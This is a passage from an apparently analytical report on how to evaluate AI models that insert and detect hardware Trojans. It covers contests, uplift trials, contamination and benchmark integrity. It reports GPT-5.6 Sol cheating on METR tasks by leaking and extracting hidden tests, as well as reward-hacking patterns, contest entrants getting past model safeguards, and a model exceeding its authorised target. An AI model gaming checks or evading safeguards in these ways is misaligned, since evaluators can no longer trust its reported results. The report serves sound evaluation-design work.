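### VeriChat and the planted Trojan

*VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant from the University of Florida that combines several of these parts. One agent rewrites the engineer's question, another searches the web and a library of 28,221 research papers, and a third writes an answer from the results. When someone uploads a design, the system compiles and synthesises it, simulates it with a testbench the model writes, and runs a formal tool that looks for violations of security rules. If a stage fails, the model revises its work and tries again, up to three times.

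In the demonstration, a user asked VeriChat about the risks of a purchased AES S-Box, a small substitution circuit inside the encryption core, and then uploaded the file. The file contained a Trojan that leaks a key through a status light after three particular bytes arrive in a row. VeriChat reported seven storage elements that an ordinary S-Box wouldn't need, triggered the Trojan in simulation and read out the key over eight clock cycles.

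The researchers had planted the Trojan themselves. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* points out that the exercise therefore shows the workflow operating on a known Trojan, and that an unknown one would be a harder test. The Trojan was also easy to spot because its extra storage elements had names such as "trojan_armed" and "leak_bit_cnt".

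The demonstration provides little evidence of what the tools added. VeriChat used GPT-4o and GPT-5 as its main models, but Saha and colleagues report no run in which either model read the file without the tools. They compared VeriChat with ChatGPT-5 on six written questions about verification, none of which involved this Trojan. The testbench VeriChat wrote contained the exact three-byte trigger, so the model had evidently found it in the code before the simulation began. The simulator confirmed what the model had found, which is valuable to an engineer but different from detecting the Trojan.

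The formal check is less convincing. Saha and colleagues describe its result as mathematical proof of the leak, but the tool reported a violation at step 1, which is too early for a trigger that needs three bytes on separate clock cycles. The tool probably started from register values the circuit wouldn't have so soon after a reset. An earlier version of the check also reported a fault in the S-Box's normal output, which the simulation had shown to be correct. If the tool raises alarms for reasons like these, it might also raise them on a clean S-Box.

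The demonstration would be much more informative if someone gave the signals neutral names, then tested the model on the clean file and the infected file, each with and without the tools. Every run should use the same questions, because the user's decision to request a full security analysis also contributed to the result.

The paper does compare one part of the system, its search method, with a simple search. The system's method found 76.4% of the facts needed to answer a set of expert questions, while the simple search found 23%. This is good evidence for the retrieval method, but the comparison didn't test whether better retrieval helps the system find more Trojans.

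### One bare pass or the best harness?

Some testers prefer to give each model a single prompt without tools, as AWS did for its software benchmark. They argue that this measures how well the model itself understands the code. Every model works under the same conditions, and a good score can't come from a simulator or from hints in the harness.

The opposing view is that attackers and engineers would both use tools such as a compiler, so testing a model with the best available harness gives a better idea of what a user could do.

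OpenAI and ARC Prize took these two positions in a July 2026 dispute over ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 38.3% this way, compared with 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark never measures only the model. ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard method without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

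François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, then rejected harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses.

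The same distinction applies to hardware. Any engineer might use a compiler, a simulator or the public CWE catalogue, but a list of warning signs drawn from the test designs would give away part of the answer.

A model's score without a harness is also an imperfect measure of its understanding. The model may recognise a Trojan but use the wrong output format, run out of tokens or make a syntax error it could quickly fix. A strong harness can also compensate for poor understanding by trying many changes until one passes. It makes sense to publish both scores, with the cost of each. A model that does well only with an elaborate harness may be less useful to a small firm, but its score could rise quickly as better tools become available.

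### Why a failure is only a lower bound

A single success with one harness shows that a model can insert a working Trojan, but a failure shows only that the model didn't manage it with that harness and budget. The best score across the harnesses tried is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

Sol's results show that a model can fail a task it is able to do. OpenAI notes that no leading model on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard had got past the first level of one game. Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its conversations were condensed, with no change to the model itself.

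A score is a lower bound on the model's ability only if the successes it counts are real. A weak checker that accepts broken Trojans can push the score above the model's true ability. In detection, recall alone can't serve as a lower bound, because a model can raise it by flagging more designs, including clean ones.

Choosing the best of many harnesses can also inflate the result. Suppose ten harnesses all have a true success rate of 50%, and the tester tries each on 20 tasks. If the results vary independently, the highest score will average about 67% by luck. The tester should therefore choose the best harness on one set of tasks and measure its score on another.

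A model's failure is more informative when testers have tried harder to help it succeed. They can report how long people spent improving the harness and plot the success rate against the budget. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, a larger one would probably produce more successes. If the rate has been flat over several doublings, a larger budget is unlikely to help, though a different harness might. Running a few tasks that the model is known to solve can also reveal whether the harness is broken.

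### Counting refusals separately

If a score counts refusals as failed attempts, a capable model with strict safeguards can rank below a weak model that answers everything. In a suite that measures misuse, the most capable model could therefore appear the least dangerous.

Leaving out the refusals doesn't fully solve the problem, because the refused tasks may have been easier or harder than the ones the model attempted. In the earlier example of 100 requests, 40 refusals and 27 successful attacks, the model's success rate if it had attempted every task could have been anywhere from 27%, if it failed all 40 refused tasks, to 67%, if it succeeded at all of them.

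Refusals also depend on the harness. An assigned role might raise a score because it helps the model write better code, or only because the model accepts more requests. Counting refusals separately shows which happened. GHOST does not report separate counts, so its results do not show which effect its role prompt had.

The tester should also say which safeguards were active. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in one test "without production safeguards". That figure describes a different system from the one customers use. Both versions are worth testing, to learn what an ordinary user would get with the safeguards on and what the model could do if they failed.

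The word "refusal" can cause confusion. VeriChat has a 92% rate of "successful refusals", meaning that it rejected 23 of 25 questions based on invented technologies. This rate measures accuracy and provides no evidence about whether VeriChat would decline to help an attacker.

Some answers fall between a refusal and an attempt. A model may return the clean design unchanged, explain a Trojan without writing it, or write one that does nothing. A scoring program would probably record all three as failures. Evaluators should read a sample of the failed answers and count cases where the model avoided the task separately from cases where it tried and got the circuit wrong.

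## Measuring what people achieve with a model's help

The tests described so far measure a model and its harness. A regulator worried about misuse may also want to know how much more a person can do with a model than without one, a difference researchers call uplift. For hardware Trojans, the main public evidence about people working with models comes from student contests.

### Two years of the CSAW contest

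CSAW is an annual student-run cybersecurity event at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering. In its AI Hardware Attack Challenge, teams use generative AI to insert vulnerabilities into open-source chip designs. *Lowering the Bar* (2025), by Jason Blocklove, Hammond Pearce and Ramesh Karri, draws on two years of entries, presumably from 2023 and 2024. NORDTECH (2024), which sponsored the contest, called the 2024 edition the first, but CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge* gives judging criteria and winners from 2023. Blocklove also organises the contest.

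NYU Tandon's page on Hammond Pearce, one of the three researchers, summarises the study. The teams attacked designs such as RISC-V processors and cryptographic accelerators, and had to demonstrate that their attacks worked. The flaws they inserted included memory backdoors, leaks of encryption keys and logic that crashes a system under certain conditions. Some teams automated the whole process, while others used a model to understand the design, find a place for the vulnerability and write fairly simple malicious code. The most effective entries came from teams whose tools needed little human oversight.

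The most specific evidence about novices comes from two entries by undergraduate teams with minimal prior knowledge of chip design or security. Both entries produced vulnerabilities of medium to high severity. NYU Tandon also writes that several teams with little hardware expertise created "sophisticated attacks", but doesn't say what made them sophisticated.

The severity ratings show how much harm the flaws could do, but not how much skill the undergraduates needed or how much of it the model supplied. In its 2023 criteria, CSAW suggested a theoretical score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium and those from 7.0 to 8.9 as high. The score is based on questions such as whether the attacker needs physical access and whether secrets leak. None of the questions is about how hard the flaw was to create, so a novice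 who connects a key register straight to an output pin could get as high a score as an expert whose leak has an elaborate trigger.

A team's total points are even harder to interpret. The 2023 judges also gave credit for choosing a widely used design, hiding the vulnerability well, demonstrating its effect and leaving more of the work to the model. A team could gain points by attacking a more popular processor, even if its model performed no better.

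Entrants also found the models' safeguards relatively easy to get around. People who want to win a contest will keep trying after a refusal, so this finding is better evidence about determined attackers than about how often safeguards stop a casual request.

### Who wrote the Trojan?

CSAW's organisers have gradually reduced what people may do themselves. The original rules, preserved in an entrant's copy, *CSAW Competition*, let people make the edits the model described. By 2024, according to NORDTECH, teams had to automate the insertion. CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack* (2025) required teams to complete every challenge with AI tools and submit all their conversations with the models.

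CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge* (2026) goes further by requiring that "no human may write the actual hardware design for the Trojan or exploit demonstration." Teams may still use deterministic tools alongside the AI. They start from a bitstream, the file that configures a field-programmable gate array, and must work out how the design functions before adding a Trojan. The qualifying round lasts two weeks, and finalists then get 24 hours with the physical boards.

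This rule bars a skilled student from writing the Trojan and crediting the model, which would be the simplest way to overstate the model's ability. But the student's knowledge can still affect the result. A student who specifies the trigger, the payload and where each goes has already made the main design decisions, and the model mostly has to translate them into code. The student can also spot a mistake in the code and tell the model which line to change.

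In a related contest, CSAW's 2025 Embedded Security Challenge, teams used language models to attack small devices, for example by measuring their power consumption. The organisers' publication, NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Special CSAW Issue 2026* (2026), reports that success depended on writing highly specific prompts, and that models become formidable tools "when properly directed by human expertise".

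With complete logs, two judges could estimate how much the students and the model each contributed to an entry. Each judge could independently record who chose the target, trigger and payload, who found each error, and how many of the model's designs the students threw away. The logs wouldn't show what the students read elsewhere or discussed with their adviser, and a team that hands in its own logs could leave some out.

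### Three other contests in 2026

Several other organisers ran or planned contests in 2026. The *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge* is part of IEEE HOST, a symposium on hardware security. NDSS's *Call for Competition Challenges* describes a contest at LAST-X, a workshop on language models and security. The *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* (2026), from SETH Lab at Texas A&M University, was for the Design Automation Conference (DAC).

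| Contest | Task | Time | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOST | Insert Trojans, then find those of other teams | One week for each phase | Build the AI system; they may paste in its Trojans but not change them |
| LAST-X | Find Trojans in netlists | Four hours | Prompt a commercial model and use a design tool |
| DAC | Find flaws, insert Trojans and defeat netlist obfuscation | About seven weeks from launch to code freeze | Build an agent that works with minimal help |

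HOST's format could produce unusually good data on how well Trojans are hidden. Each team receives a copy of the design from every other team, so with six teams, each Trojan would be tested against five different detection systems, whereas GHOST's Trojans were originally tested against one machine-learning detector. When a team missed a Trojan, a table of which teams found which Trojans would show whether the Trojan was well hidden or that team's detection was weak.

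The detection scores would need careful interpretation, because every copy contains Trojans and there is no clean copy on which to count false alarms. The defenders had also attacked the same design two weeks earlier, so they presumably still had the original. Even without it, they could compare the copies with each other, since a line that differs in only one copy probably belongs to that team's Trojan. Unless the full rules forbade this, a team might score highly just by having an AI system compare files. It is also unclear how hard the search was, because IEEE HOST describes the target as "small benchmark circuits" in one place and as a large open-source project in another.

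IEEE HOST's *HOST 2026 Awards* (2026) names the winners as Probably Secure, Byte by Byte and ASEEC Lab, but gives no detection rates.

LAST-X controls the conditions better. All teams get the same circuits, design tool and four-hour period, and the organisers log every exchange with the model. But each team picks its own model, so a difference in scores could come from the model or the people. The team that correctly detects the most Trojans wins. NDSS mentions no penalty for false alarms, and every circuit contains at least one Trojan, so teams have reason to report anything suspicious. LAST-X's *Workshop Program* lists the contest for an afternoon but gives no results.

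The DAC contest comes closest to testing agents without human help. The teams had to freeze their code on 15 July, 11 days before the final, so nobody could repair an agent after seeing it fail there. The judges planned to grade how reliably each agent succeeded, how little help it needed and how well it worked on different targets, along with its dashboard and its novelty. The first three grades would be useful evidence if the organisers published them separately, but SETH Lab has posted no results.

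People still shaped those agents beforehand, and the harness can change a score a lot. Finalists also received the test environment before the freeze. The date for this is 9 July in the timeline but 25 June in the submission guidelines, so they had either six days or nearly three weeks to tune their agents to it. A final on unseen designs would better test whether an agent works on designs it wasn't tuned for.

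### What a winning entry proves

A working Trojan in a contest shows that a team could build one with a model's help in the time allowed, but not how likely another team would be to succeed.

One limitation of contest results is that the entrants choose to take part, so their results are weak evidence of what someone who has never seen a chip design could do. In 2025, the contest's first task was to add Trojans to an AES core at three levels of difficulty. CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge 2025* (2025) lists teams from the Indian Institute of Technology, Kanpur, and the University of New South Wales in first and second place, with two entries sharing third. One of the third-placed entrants was Md Omar Faruque of New Mexico State University, presumably the same Md Omar Faruque who is the first author of GHOST. The other was a team of five students, whose mentor, according to RPI (Rensselaer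 Polytechnic Institute), was Professor Kanad Basu. Basu then co-chaired the 2026 hacking competition at HOST.

Even the two undergraduate teams weren't typical novices, because they had chosen to spend their time on a hardware-hacking contest.

The failures also go unreported. The NYU Center for Cybersecurity counts more than 3,000 participants and 500 finalists across all 12 of CSAW's 2025 contests, but for AI Hardware Attack it lists only the first-place team. If 50 teams each had a 5% chance of producing a working attack, at least one would succeed 92% of the time. Someone who saw only the winner could easily overestimate the other teams' chances.

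The number of novice teams, which NYU Tandon doesn't give, matters for the same reason. If two teams entered and both succeeded, the Wilson interval for their success rate would run from 34% to 100%, but if two of 20 succeeded, it would run from 3% to 30%.

People also select among a model's outputs. A team can discard 30 broken Trojans and submit the one that works, so a winning entry doesn't measure the model's success rate per attempt.

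The most serious gap in these contests is that nobody works without a model. Blocklove told NYU that "AI tools definitely simplify the process of adding these vulnerabilities". He may well be right, and he has read far more of the entries than most people. But Trust-Hub documents many Trojans that people made without a language model. A motivated undergraduate with those files, a Verilog tutorial and a few weeks might also produce a medium-severity flaw. Without a comparison group working that way, the contests can't show how much easier the models made the task.

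They can still show what is possible. One fully automated Trojan, with complete logs and an independent check that its payload works, would show that a model can create one without a person writing the code.

The logs and code also make a proper measurement possible. IEEE HOST requires teams to make their insertion and detection systems open source. Someone who hadn't entered could run a winning system 20 times on each of 30 new designs, with no help from its makers, and count the successes. This would give a success rate instead of a single prize-winning result. The disadvantage of making insertion systems open source is that attackers can download them too.

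### How a biology trial measured uplift

None of the contests or studies here includes a randomised trial for hardware Trojans, in which chance decides who gets a model. Biology, where people worry that models could help novices make viruses, offers a good example. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

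The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks modeled parts of the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and let them try each task as often as they liked.

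All participants had the same four hours of training in how to use language models before they were randomly assigned to groups. The internet group then couldn't use any chatbot or the AI summaries in search engines, and neither group could ask other people for help. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no sign that models helped people complete the whole sequence, but it can't rule out that they more than doubled the success rate.

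The trial had so little precision because the tasks were too hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, so they needed about 75 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A larger pilot might have shown that the tasks were too hard before 153 people spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory.

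The partial results look better for the models. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). The model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a gain of about 1.4 times for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but it is weaker evidence than the main outcome because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

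These numbers probably don't carry over to chip design. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn sterile technique by watching someone. Someone editing RTL can paste a model's answer straight into the design and have a compiler check it within seconds, which could make uplift larger in hardware. The models were also from mid-2025, and many participants used them lightly. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image.

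### A trial with hardware designs

The biology trial's structure would suit hardware. Both groups would get the same designs, compiler, simulator and access to ordinary web pages, and one would also get a model. The main outcome could be whether a participant produces a Trojan that passes the original tests, acts when its trigger occurs and survives synthesis. A program could check all three conditions without any record of who had a model, which is simpler than blinding laboratory staff.

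The intermediate steps are worth recording too, but they can't replace the main outcome. In the biology trial, people with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they asked for the right materials about as often as people without them. A hardware trial could find that a model helps novices produce code that compiles but contains no working Trojan.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 0.05 threshold, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

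n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with a model, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. If 20% of people succeed without a model and 40% with one, this gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04 = 78.4, or about 80 people per group. Fisher's exact test, which Hong and colleagues used, is more conservative and would need about 90 per group.

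| Success without a model | Success with a model | People per group |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 60% | about 20 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 20% | 30% | about 290 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 320 |

The last row starts from the success rate in the biology trial's internet group. Detecting a doubling takes far more people when the starting rate is low than when it is moderate, so the tasks should be easy enough for a fair share of the control group to finish. The figures are numbers of independent results, so if students work in teams of four, as CSAW allows, 80 results per group means 80 teams, or 320 students, in each group.

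Giving each person several short tasks would reduce the number of people needed. Suppose each person works on ten designs, and two results from the same person have a correlation of 0.3. Ten results then carry as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 2.7, independent ones, so about 30 people per group would be enough. Results might differ for other designs, though.

An insertion trial would also teach dozens of people to make Trojans, so a detection trial may be a better place to start. A chip firm could use the results directly if the participants were working engineers. Results for novices might be quite different, because they are less able to tell when a model is wrong.

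LAST-X already has much of what a detection trial needs, including a time limit, shared circuits and automatic logs. The organisers could add clean circuits and have each team work with a model for two hours and without one for the other two, in random order. This would be fairer to the entrants than denying half of them a model all afternoon. But a team that starts with the model might learn from it where Trojans usually sit and use that in the second half. Comparing only the first halves would avoid this but discard half the data.

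## Checking for memorised answers and shortcuts

A test of detection or repair measures skill only if the right answers come from analysing the circuit. A model can also get them by comparing the design with a clean copy, remembering them from its training data or exploiting flaws in the checker.

### Comparing versions of the code

*AttackonCTF* comes from the organisers of HackTheSilicon, a series of hardware-security contests run with Intel and Synopsys. The series has held 15 competitions since 2018, with more than 1,600 participants. The organisers take an open-source chip design, plant vulnerabilities based on real ones and ask teams to find them.

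The original design is public, so a team could find the planted bugs just by listing the lines that changed. To prevent this, the organisers require a report on each bug that explains its impact, names its CWE category and includes a working exploit. But a language model can now write a convincing report from the list of changes, so the requirement no longer offers much protection.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on designs from three 2025 contests, all based on OpenTitan. The 50 vulnerabilities cover 27 CWE categories and 26 hardware modules. They tried four detection methods, with three runs per setting, and published one figure for both models together:

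| Method | What the model received | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---:|
| List of changes | Only the differences between the altered code and the public original | 83.3% |
| Repository search | The altered file and related code from the OpenTitan repository | 75.0% |
| Repository and history | The same, plus past commits and discussions of changes | 77.1% |
| Repository and CWE | The altered file, related code and CWE entries with examples | 77.1% |

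With the last three methods, the model received no list of changes, but the repository it searched contained the original code, so it could have compared the original and modified code itself.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite the designs without changing what the circuits do. It renamed signals, reorganised the control logic, swapped expressions for equivalent ones, added harmless edits and scattered the clues to each weakness. An equivalence checker confirmed that each rewritten circuit still behaved the same way. They ran the first and last methods again on these versions:

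| Method and measure | Original code | Fully rewritten | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| List of changes: detection rate | 83.3% | 54.3% | 29.0 | 35% |
| List of changes: accuracy | 67.2% | 15.5% | 51.7 | 77% |
| Repository and CWE: detection rate | 77.1% | 48.9% | 28.2 | 37% |
| Repository and CWE: accuracy | 69.2% | 15.3% | 53.9 | 78% |

The abstract of *AttackonCTF* reports that accuracy fell by 50% when the rewriting was set to 10%, and by 78.6% when it was set to 100%. Both are relative falls. The larger one can't be in percentage points, because accuracy started below 70%. For the 10% setting, the results section gives a range of 48% to 55%, which means that accuracy fell to between 30% and 36%. The researchers don't define what the 10% is a share of, but their tool chooses code around the vulnerabilities to rewrite, so it may have changed the most important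 lines even at that setting.

"Accuracy" here means precision, and it fell mostly because the models raised far more false alarms. Assuming one correct report per vulnerability found, the list-of-changes method raised about 41 false alarms per 100 planted vulnerabilities on the original code and about 296 on the rewritten code. The lower detection rate would have reduced precision only to 57% if the number of false alarms had stayed the same.

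### A blocked shortcut or a harder task?

The researchers argue that rewriting a circuit's code should barely affect a model that reasons about security, because the circuit still does the same thing. They conclude that the models were comparing code instead of reasoning about security.

For the list-of-changes method, this conclusion follows from the experiment's design, because the model received only the changes. Rewriting the code filled the list with harmless edits, and the model had to judge each one without seeing the whole file. An engineer given the same list would probably raise more false alarms too. On the original code, the models also can't have been reporting every change, since that would have found all of the planted bugs instead of 83%.

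The result for the repository-and-CWE method is more interesting because the model had the whole file. But the rewriting deliberately obscured clues an honest reviewer would use, such as helpful signal names. TrojanWhisper's reworded code had the same problem. The four methods' similar detection rates also don't show that they worked in the same way.

Several controls could separate the two explanations:

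- Engineers could review the original and rewritten designs without a clean copy. If they found as many bugs in both, with no more false alarms, the rewriting probably didn't make the code much harder to analyse.
- Conventional tools could check both versions. A formal tool should get the same result on equivalent circuits, which would confirm that the bugs are still there, but it wouldn't show how hard the code is to read. A tool that looks for suspicious patterns in the text would tell us more about that.
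- The tester could rewrite the clean copy in exactly the same way and let the model search that version. The planted bug would again be the only difference. If the scores recovered, the models had depended on the comparison.
- The model could review both versions with no repository at all. If rewriting lowered the scores just as much, a blocked comparison would be a poor explanation.

*AttackonCTF* reports none of these. The researchers describe the rewritten code as readable for humans, but they don't report asking anyone to review it.

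The study is still good evidence that scores on these designs would overstate how well a model reviews a block with no public original. It doesn't show that the models can't reason about security, because they found about half of the vulnerabilities after full rewriting. However, only about one in six or seven of their reports was correct, and a detector that reports more will find some bugs by luck.

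If a benchmark's threat model rules out access to a clean copy of the design, leaving that copy out of the prompt is not enough. OpenTitan is on the public internet, so an agent could download it or retrieve it with a search tool, and the model may already have learned it in training.

### Answers in the training data

Contamination means that material from a benchmark was in a model's training data. Public hardware suites are especially prone to contamination. Trust-Hub documents the location and effect of its Trojans, GHOST's infected designs were free to download from 2024 until Faruque and colleagues restricted access, and contest teams often publish their solutions. HackTheSilicon's bugs also serve as examples in the CWE catalogue, so a model that looks up a CWE entry might retrieve a bug from an earlier contest.

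It helps to withhold the answers, as AWS did with the labels of its software benchmark. But this offers little protection when the clean design is public, because anyone can recover the labels by comparing that design with the benchmark's version.

Memorisation affects detection and insertion differently. In detection, remembering either the clean or the infected file can reveal the answer. In insertion, a model that copies a known Trojan has still produced something an attacker could use, but its success is weak evidence that it could write a new one for an unfamiliar design.

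In *VeriContaminated*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) used two tests to look for contamination in VerilogEval and RTLLM, popular benchmarks in which models write Verilog from a description. Neither benchmark covers Trojans, but the same methods could apply to a Trojan suite.

For a test called CDD, the researchers asked each model for 50 answers to the same problem and measured how many tokens would have to change to turn one answer into another. If the answers are nearly identical, the model may be reciting something it saw in training.

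The other test, Min-K% Prob, takes the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the least likely K% of tokens in a text. If a line of code has ten tokens and K is 20, the test uses the two least likely. If their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, the mean is about 0.39. If they are 0.02 and 0.01, it is about 0.014. Unfamiliar code usually contains a few tokens with low probabilities, so the higher value suggests that the model has seen the line before.

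These are some of the results for RTLLM, with the share of problems that each test flagged and the share that the model solved:

| Model | Flagged by repetition | Flagged by Min-K% Prob | Solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 98% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 32% |
| CodeQwen 1.5 | 78% | 10% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 58% | 8% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 | 24% | 84% | 0% |
| GPT-2 | 4% | 0% | 0% |

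The two GPT models in the first rows also scored at least 97% on both tests for VerilogEval. Wang and colleagues think this explains the models' strong results, but GPT-4o can't have remembered a correct answer to every problem, because it failed more than half of the problems in RTLLM.

A confident model would also repeat itself on problems it had never seen, especially since there are only a few natural ways to write an 8-bit adder. The Min-K% Prob results may have the same weakness. Judging by their explanation of these results, the researchers appear to have scored text the models generated instead of the reference solutions. If so, the test measures confidence more than memory.

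The tests also disagree about which models are contaminated. For LLaMA 2, the repetition test flags few problems and Min-K% Prob flags many, while the reverse is true for CodeQwen 1.5. The results also depend on the thresholds. At its loosest settings, the repetition test flags over 90% of the problems in both benchmarks. Running both tests on new problems that no model could have seen would show how often each gives a false positive, but Wang and colleagues report no such control.

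Their most direct evidence comes from comparing the benchmarks with known training data. The training sets of two hardware models, RTLCoder and VeriGen, contained code closely resembling the benchmarks' reference solutions. Xiao and colleagues also took the clean designs in the TrojanLoC dataset from VeriGen's collection, so a model trained on that collection may recognise them.

Wang and colleagues also tried a remedy called TED, which discards a model's most repetitive answers before calculating its score. They first trained two copies of LLaMA 3.1, one on each of the overlapping datasets, so they knew that both were contaminated. The pass rates of both copies fell as TED discarded more answers. But TED can also discard a correct answer that the model repeats without having memorised it, so the lower score isn't necessarily closer to the model's real ability.

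### Renewing the tasks

A more reliable approach is to use tasks that appeared after the model's training cutoff. *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that applies this idea to designs from Tiny Tapeout, a programme that lets people share the cost of manufacturing small chips. The programme collects new designs two to five times a year. For each task, the researchers remove one module from a design, and the model has to recreate it from the surrounding code.

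People often resubmit old designs with small changes, so a new batch can contain old material. Ghorab and colleagues search for files that are at least about 70% similar and keep only the oldest version, so that later copies don't pass as new tasks in newer batches. The first release had 1,114 tasks. HPAI-BSC's *LLMs for Chip Design*, the project's dataset page, lists a second release from July 2026 with about 1,150 tasks.

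To check for contamination, Ghorab and colleagues applied Min-K% Prob to reference solutions from NotSoTiny and RTLLM, using 11 models from the second half of 2024. RTLLM's solutions were consistently more predictable to the models. This fits with contamination, although RTLLM's circuits may also be more conventional.

The scores for each batch also show no sign of a large benefit from memory, though the batches may differ in difficulty. If memory helped a lot, the models should have done best on the oldest designs, but the four largest models all had their lowest scores on that batch, with success rates from 7% to 18%.

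A builder could use the same method for Trojans, planting new ones in each new batch of designs and retiring the old ones. Every new task would need its own check, because nobody has used it before. *SpecRead* (2026), a test of how well models understand hardware specifications, checks some of its planted contradictions by simulating the circuit to confirm that its behaviour changes. Tiny Tapeout's designs average only 118 lines per task, so they can't replace tests on whole chips. Scores from different releases aren't directly comparable unless the tester runs the same models on both.

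For natural bugs, the date of the fix can serve the same purpose. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) tested its vulnerability-finding agents on 34 known bugs in the firmware of Caliptra, an open-source security block for data-centre chips. Caliptra's maintainers fixed every bug after the models' published training cutoffs. The agents found ten bugs with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon, compared with seven and 12 for the best simpler agent. If the published cutoffs are right, the models couldn't have learned these fixes in training, although they might have seen earlier public discussion of a bug.

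In *HWE-Bench*, Cui, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 417 repair tasks from the public history of six hardware projects, including 245 from OpenTitan. The best agent solved 70.7% of the tasks. They checked that the task descriptions didn't reveal the fixes, but they report no test of whether the models had memorised them. A useful first check would be to compare each model's results on fixes made before and after its training cutoff.

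Rewriting can also help measure contamination if the tester rewrites new designs as well as old ones. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the Trojans in old public designs and 60% after rewriting, while its rate on new designs falls from 55% to 45%. Rewriting lowers the rate by 10 points even on designs the detector can't have memorised, so familiarity probably accounts for only about 10 of the 20 points lost on the old designs. This assumes that rewriting makes old and new designs harder to analyse by the same amount.

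### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent that can run programs has more ways to cheat than a model that answers one prompt. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example in June involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half of the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person.

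METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

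The result depended enormously on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

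Testers face the same choice with a hardware suite. If an agent passes 60 of 100 repair tasks but cheats on 20 of those, its score is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if those 20 tasks are left out. None of these scores shows how many tasks the agent would have passed without the loophole, so the tester should fix it and run the 20 tasks again.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) sorts such behaviour into six categories. Three are easy to picture in hardware:

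- Leaked information: a repair agent finds the official fix in a file that the builder forgot to remove.
- Exploiting the scoring program: a design prints the word "PASS" during simulation, and the program that reads the output takes it for the verdict.
- Fitting the visible tests: an encryption core returns stored answers for the keys in the testbench and nonsense for all others.

Weak tests can also pass incorrect designs when nobody is trying to cheat. In *NotSoTiny*, 95% to 97% of the models' answers that compiled also passed the Tiny Tapeout designers' own testbenches, but formal checking showed that even the best models wrote an equivalent module only about 20% of the time. Half of the projects had testbenches with at most one check for a correct result, which gives an agent under pressure to pass little reason to write a correct design.

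### Keeping the checker out of reach

The agent shouldn't be able to read or change whatever decides its score. The simplest way to ensure this is to wait until it has finished, copy its design files to a separate machine and run the tests there. Cui and colleagues run their tests on the final patch after the agent stops. They write that the software image for each task includes the test script, so anyone reusing the benchmark should confirm that the agent's copy of the image doesn't contain it.

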